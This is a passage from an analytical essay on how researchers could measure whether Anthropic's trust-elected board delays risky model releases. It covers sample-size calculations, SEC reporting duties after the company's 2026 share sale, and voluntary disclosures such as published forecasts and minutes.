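Suppose, for simplicity, that researchers could identify the risky releases and wanted to know only whether boards with trusts delayed them more often. If ordinary boards delay a share p₁ of these releases and trust boards delay a share p₂, the number of decisions needed from each kind of board is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

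where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If ordinary boards delay 10% of risky releases and trust boards delay 30%, n is about 62.

| Ordinary boards delay | Trust boards delay | Decisions needed from each kind | Years at six decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 | More than 3 |
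| 10% | 30% | 62 | More than 10 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | More than 33 |

These times assume that one company with a trust and one without each make six such decisions a year. A study of a single company before and after it gained a trust would take twice as long. Counting minor updates would enlarge the sample, but mostly with decisions on which no one expects the boards to differ.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but the same directors often judge several versions of one model using the same tests. If the decisions within each year had a correlation of 0.2, the required sample would double, because 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2. Researchers would then need 124 decisions of each kind, which would take more than 20 years to collect.

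Even 1,000 decisions would not show whether a trust helps if they all came from two companies, because the companies would also differ in their founders, products and finances. Five companies with trusts and five without could supply 62 decisions per group in just over two years, but no one can find five AI developers with comparable trusts.

Grading decisions gives more information per decision than counting delays. If files from trust boards scored 0.8 standard deviations higher (a measure of how much grades typically vary), about 25 files from each kind of board would be enough to detect the difference. Collecting that many from one pair of companies would still take four years, and the study couldn't separate the trust's effect from the effects of other differences between the companies.

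### What Anthropic must now publish

Anthropic became subject to the reporting rules for public companies when it sold shares in November 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared its registration effective on November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced. Its filings had already made some private terms public. The 33 exhibits show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Researchers studying the board's decisions would want to know about this condition because a delay would be more expensive if it caused Anthropic to miss the targets.

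Public companies must report the results of a shareholder vote, including a vote by written consent, on a Form 8-K within four business days, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Form 8-K Disclosure of Shareholder Meetings* (2014). On that wording, Anthropic should have to report when the trust uses its single share to elect or remove a director, but it would not have to reveal how the trustees voted.

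If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the circumstances. The SEC's staff interpret this broadly, to include a disagreement about how a board dealt with a director accused of leaking information. They cite a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard in guidance reproduced by PwC. The rule applies to directors, so a trustee could resign in protest without triggering it.

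Companies must also file their material agreements as exhibits, including any that become material later (SEC, 2017). This rule could apply to the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement that loops wanted Anthropic to publish, if Anthropic is a party to them.

Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance rules but not from these reports. In its October filing, Anthropic also did not claim to be an "emerging growth company", a status that lets smaller newcomers disclose less.

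A company that decides not to renominate a director need not file a Form 8-K unless the director then resigns or refuses to stand for re-election, according to other staff guidance that PwC reproduces. A serious dispute could therefore go undisclosed when a director leaves at the end of a term. No SEC rule requires a company to publish its board's minutes or forecasts.

The SEC may also relax some of the duties it places on companies. It proposed rescinding the rule that lets shareholders put their own proposals on a company's ballot (SEC, 2026), as *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reported in September. Anthropic's founders could defeat a shareholder proposal anyway, but the vote would show what other investors wanted. In November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed simplifying the rules on disclosing executives' and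 directors' pay. Outsiders need details of directors' pay to see whether trust-elected directors receive shares that would lose value if the directors delayed a model.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that investors' questions would bring out more information than the law requires, because companies want investors to trust them. He is probably right about finances and major incidents, but investors have less reason to ask whether the board was careful enough about harm to other people.

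### Disclosures that would help more

Anthropic could volunteer much of what researchers would need.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The full trust agreement and any Voting Agreement | Who can punish trustees for an unpopular decision | Small, though opponents might find weaknesses to exploit |
| Yearly counts of proposals that the board approved, changed or delayed, grouped by risk | Whether the board's behavior changes as seats change hands | Managers could submit bad proposals so that directors appear to improve them |
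| Forecasts, published three years after each decision | How well directors judge risk | Lawyers could use them against the company after an accident |
| Decision files, for reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements | How well the board decides, whatever the outcome | Leaks, staff time and less frank board papers |
| Minutes, published after five years | Who asked for which changes | More guarded discussion |
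| The reasons for each trustee's departure | Whether trustees leave over disagreements | Less privacy for trustees |

Anthropic should publish the trust agreement first, because doing so would not inhibit discussion in the boardroom. Recorded forecasts would probably add the most for the effort involved. To prove that nobody had altered them, Anthropic could publish a digital fingerprint of each forecast file, a short code calculated from the file, on the day of the decision. Almost any later change to the file would produce a different code, and the code reveals nothing useful about the contents of a well-protected file.

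Recording forecasts carries a serious legal risk. If directors wrote down a 2% chance of mass harm, released the model and the harm occurred, victims' lawyers would show that number to a jury, and the jurors would be prone to the same outcome bias as Baron and Hershey's students. Directors who expected this might write down 0.1% or refuse to give a number. A law could keep such forecasts out of court, but it would also deprive victims of evidence when a board had been reckless. Anthropic could instead give the forecasts to an outside reviewer who published only the scores. That would make the numbers less conspicuous, although a court might still order the company to hand them over.
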